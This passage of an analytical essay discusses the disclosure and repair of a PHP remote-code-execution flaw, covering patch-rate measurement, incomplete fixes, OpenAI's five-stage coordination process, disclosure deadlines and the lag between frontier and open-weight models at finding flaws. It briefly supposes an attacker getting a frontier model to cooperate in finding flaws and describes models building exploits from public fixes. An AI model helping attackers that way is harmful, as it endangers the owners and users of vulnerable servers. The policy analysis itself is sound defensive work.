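Measuring the result from outside is hard too. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* follows PHP services on the internet by the version they report. It counts a service as patched when one scan finds an affected version and a later scan finds a fixed one. This is a sensible way to follow a trend, but the version number can be misleading. PixelsTech, a programming site, gives the example of Ubuntu 24.04, a common version of Linux. Its makers add security fixes to the PHP they already supply without raising the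 version number, so a fully patched machine still reports PHP 8.3.6, and a scanner that relies on that number will count it as vulnerable.

The opposite mistake can also happen if an owner installs the new files without restarting PHP, because the old code keeps running in memory. Many servers also hide their version. So a patch rate based only on version numbers isn't reliable to within a few percentage points, and it could be badly wrong for some groups of servers. Hosting companies could produce much better figures, because they can check the installed code on their own machines.

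Some servers were never going to get the official fix, including the roughly 15 per cent of known PHP addresses that reported an unsupported version. Upgrading PHP can break an old website, and the people who wrote it may have left years ago. Even if every other owner had installed the October release within a day, attackers would still have had many targets among these servers.

### The repairs of November

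The release of 21 October was also incomplete. Two days later, someone publicly disclosed another remote code execution flaw, CVE-2026-115560, in the code that tracks the progress of file uploads. The Hacker News warned that no patch existed. *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on 26 October that PHP's developers had not rushed out a release this time. In November, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reported that a fix was about to arrive.

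The official repair for the upload flaw came on 19 November, in a release that fixed seven critical flaws, including the one left by the incomplete October fix. The upload flaw had been public for 27 days by then, compared with the 23 hours between the leak and the release in October. Few sites seem to have closed because of it. Owners may have judged it harder to exploit, or they may have been tired of emergencies.

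An attacker who exploited the November flaws could crash a PHP process or run code with that process's permissions. On a well-configured server these permissions are limited, so taking over the whole machine requires another flaw. That is presumably why the hackers who attacked the firewalls combined PHP2Shell with another exploit. But a website's PHP process can usually read the site's database, which is often what a thief wants.

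On 23 November, four days after the seven repairs, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another related flaw, in how PHP replaces stored information about a visitor's session. Wiz's researchers had warned in October that PHP probably contained more variants of the same mistake. Publicity after 21 October made these easier to find by showing people which part of PHP to study. The repair of PHP2Shell took 110 days from Calif's first find, rather than 81, if counted to the November release.

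*How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the security team as a small group of volunteers and paid contractors with limited time. In May 2026, the foundation set up a second team to sort reports and coordinate repairs. It also uses Daybreak Red, OpenAI's restricted service, to check reports and exploits. AI can speed up that checking, but it can't settle disagreements like the one that stalled the repair from 2024.

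### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI's five-stage process is an attempt to make the next such repair more orderly. As Zorz describes it, the stages are:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, build a fix and test it. They also set frontier models to look for ways round the fix and for related flaws.
2. Organisations that protect many others get a head start on preparing their own repairs and filters.
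3. The responders inform governments. For PHP, these included CISA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's Super Intelligence Force.
4. Once the plan is settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, hosting companies and operators.
5. After the release, the responders publish guidance and help operators install the fix.

Each participant is supposed to receive only what its job requires. One company might need the traces an attack leaves in network logs, while another might need a working exploit. The group would reconsider the date if the flaw leaked, if attacks began, if a public code change revealed it, or if slow repair was increasing the danger.

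PHP's experience supports the emphasis on testing in the first stage. Wiz, Calif and OpenAI all helped to verify the October patch, and it was still incomplete. Their tests may have caught worse mistakes, but the failure means that frontier models can't yet certify a difficult repair. The fourth stage is the riskiest for secrecy, because more people learn the details just when everyone involved knows that a date is near. The October leak happened at about that point. A partial remedy would be to keep this stage as short as possible, perhaps a day for hosting companies that can install a fix automatically, and to give slower organisations a filter in advance instead of the details.

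OpenAI leaves open how long disclosure periods should be, who should repair old versions that no longer get updates, and whether a government or company that has lost administrative access to its own system should be allowed to use a flaw to get back in and patch it. In that last case, the government or company would at least be entitled to manage the system. OpenAI's bolder, longer-term idea is to scan the whole internet permanently and either alert the owners of vulnerable sites or repair the sites automatically. Alerts seem clearly useful, but automatic repair without the owner's consent would be much harder to defend. A patch can break a hospital's booking system, and a service that could change code on millions of servers would be a very valuable target for attackers.

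### Shorter deadlines

Rediscovery is the best argument for cutting the customary 90-day deadline, perhaps to 30 days. If other people can find a flaw within weeks, each week of secrecy protects less than it used to. JFrog, a software company that has worked with OpenAI on zero-day flaws, argues that a supplier that leaves an AI-found flaw unrepaired for weeks is giving "a gift to attackers". JFrog had in mind a supplier with paid staff and its own customers. The argument is convincing for such companies, because they can often work faster and a deadline gives them a reason to do so.

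For PHP, a strict 30-day deadline from 11 August would have expired on 10 September, 41 days before the fix. A 90-day deadline would have expired on 9 November, 19 days after the fix. If attackers need 180 days on average to find the flaw, as guessed earlier, they would have had a 20 per cent chance of finding it in the 41 days before the fix. Publishing it on 10 September would have made it almost certain that attackers knew about it in that period, and would have revealed it to all of them at once.

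A shorter deadline would have helped only if it had produced a fix sooner. If PHP's developers could have finished in 30 days, attackers' chance of finding the flaw between the report and the fix would have fallen from about 33 per cent to 15 per cent. But the repair was already the foundation's top priority, so its developers would more likely have released an even less complete patch or missed the deadline.

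A deadline set by an outsider might have done more good in 2024, when PHP's developers couldn't agree on a remedy, because it could have forced them to choose. The length of the deadline therefore seems to matter less than whether anyone is making progress. A sensible rule might set a default of 30 days and allow an extension if the maintainers can show they are preparing a tested repair. It should also provide money or engineers for projects run by volunteers, because publishing a flaw doesn't give them more people to fix it.

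An attacker using a model to read every code change could have recognised the Brotli flaw in the eight months between its public correction and the release. A repair to open-source software sometimes needs to reach users as soon as it is publicly visible, even if no one has announced a flaw.

### Repair time and the capability lag

The PHP dates allow a rough test of whether defenders can repair a flaw before an open-weight model can find it. The test counts from 31 July, with GPT-5.6 Sol available to everyone. It assumes that an equally capable open-weight model appears either four or seven months later (30 November or 28 February), the ends of the range that government testers have reported. It also assumes that attackers use only open-weight models, that nothing leaks, and that attackers find the flaw on the day the new model appears. The last assumption favours attackers only slightly,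 since Calif made its first find in two days.

| | Day the fix is ready | Time to spare with a four-month lag | Time to spare with a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The October fix | 82 | 40 days | 130 days |
| The November fix | 111 | 11 days | 101 days |
| An audit that starts 60 days later and takes as long as the October fix | 142 | None; 20 days late | 70 days |

On these assumptions, PHP's defenders won, partly because Calif began its audit almost as soon as the model was available. If Calif had chosen another target first and reached PHP two months later, attackers would have overtaken the defenders under the shorter lag. Many programs will have to wait much longer than PHP did, because thousands are widely used and there are few teams like Calif. The 11-day margin is also small, given that the lag is estimated from tests that may not reflect this kind of search.

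The assumption that attackers use only open-weight models matters even more. An attacker who gets a frontier model to cooperate has no lag and differs from Calif only in luck and effort. Once the PHP CVE numbers circulated, the times being compared fell from months to hours.

Once a fix is public, open-weight models' lag behind the frontier offers little protection, because they are nearly as good as frontier models at guided tasks such as working back from a fix to the flaw. GLM-5.3 built its Firefox exploit this way. Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress* reports that attack tools appeared on GitHub within hours of a researcher disclosing a serious WordPress flaw on 17 July 2026.

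Owners are slower than that. If owners patched one in ten of the remaining vulnerable servers each day, a rate invented for illustration, about 48 per cent (0.9⁷) would still be vulnerable after a week and about 4 per cent after a month. Four per cent of the 5.1 million PHP addresses that VirusTotal identified would be more than 200,000. If automatic updates raised the daily rate to one in two, less than 1 per cent would remain vulnerable after a week. Faster patching would protect against both criminals and governments, whichever model they used and whoever had found the flaw.
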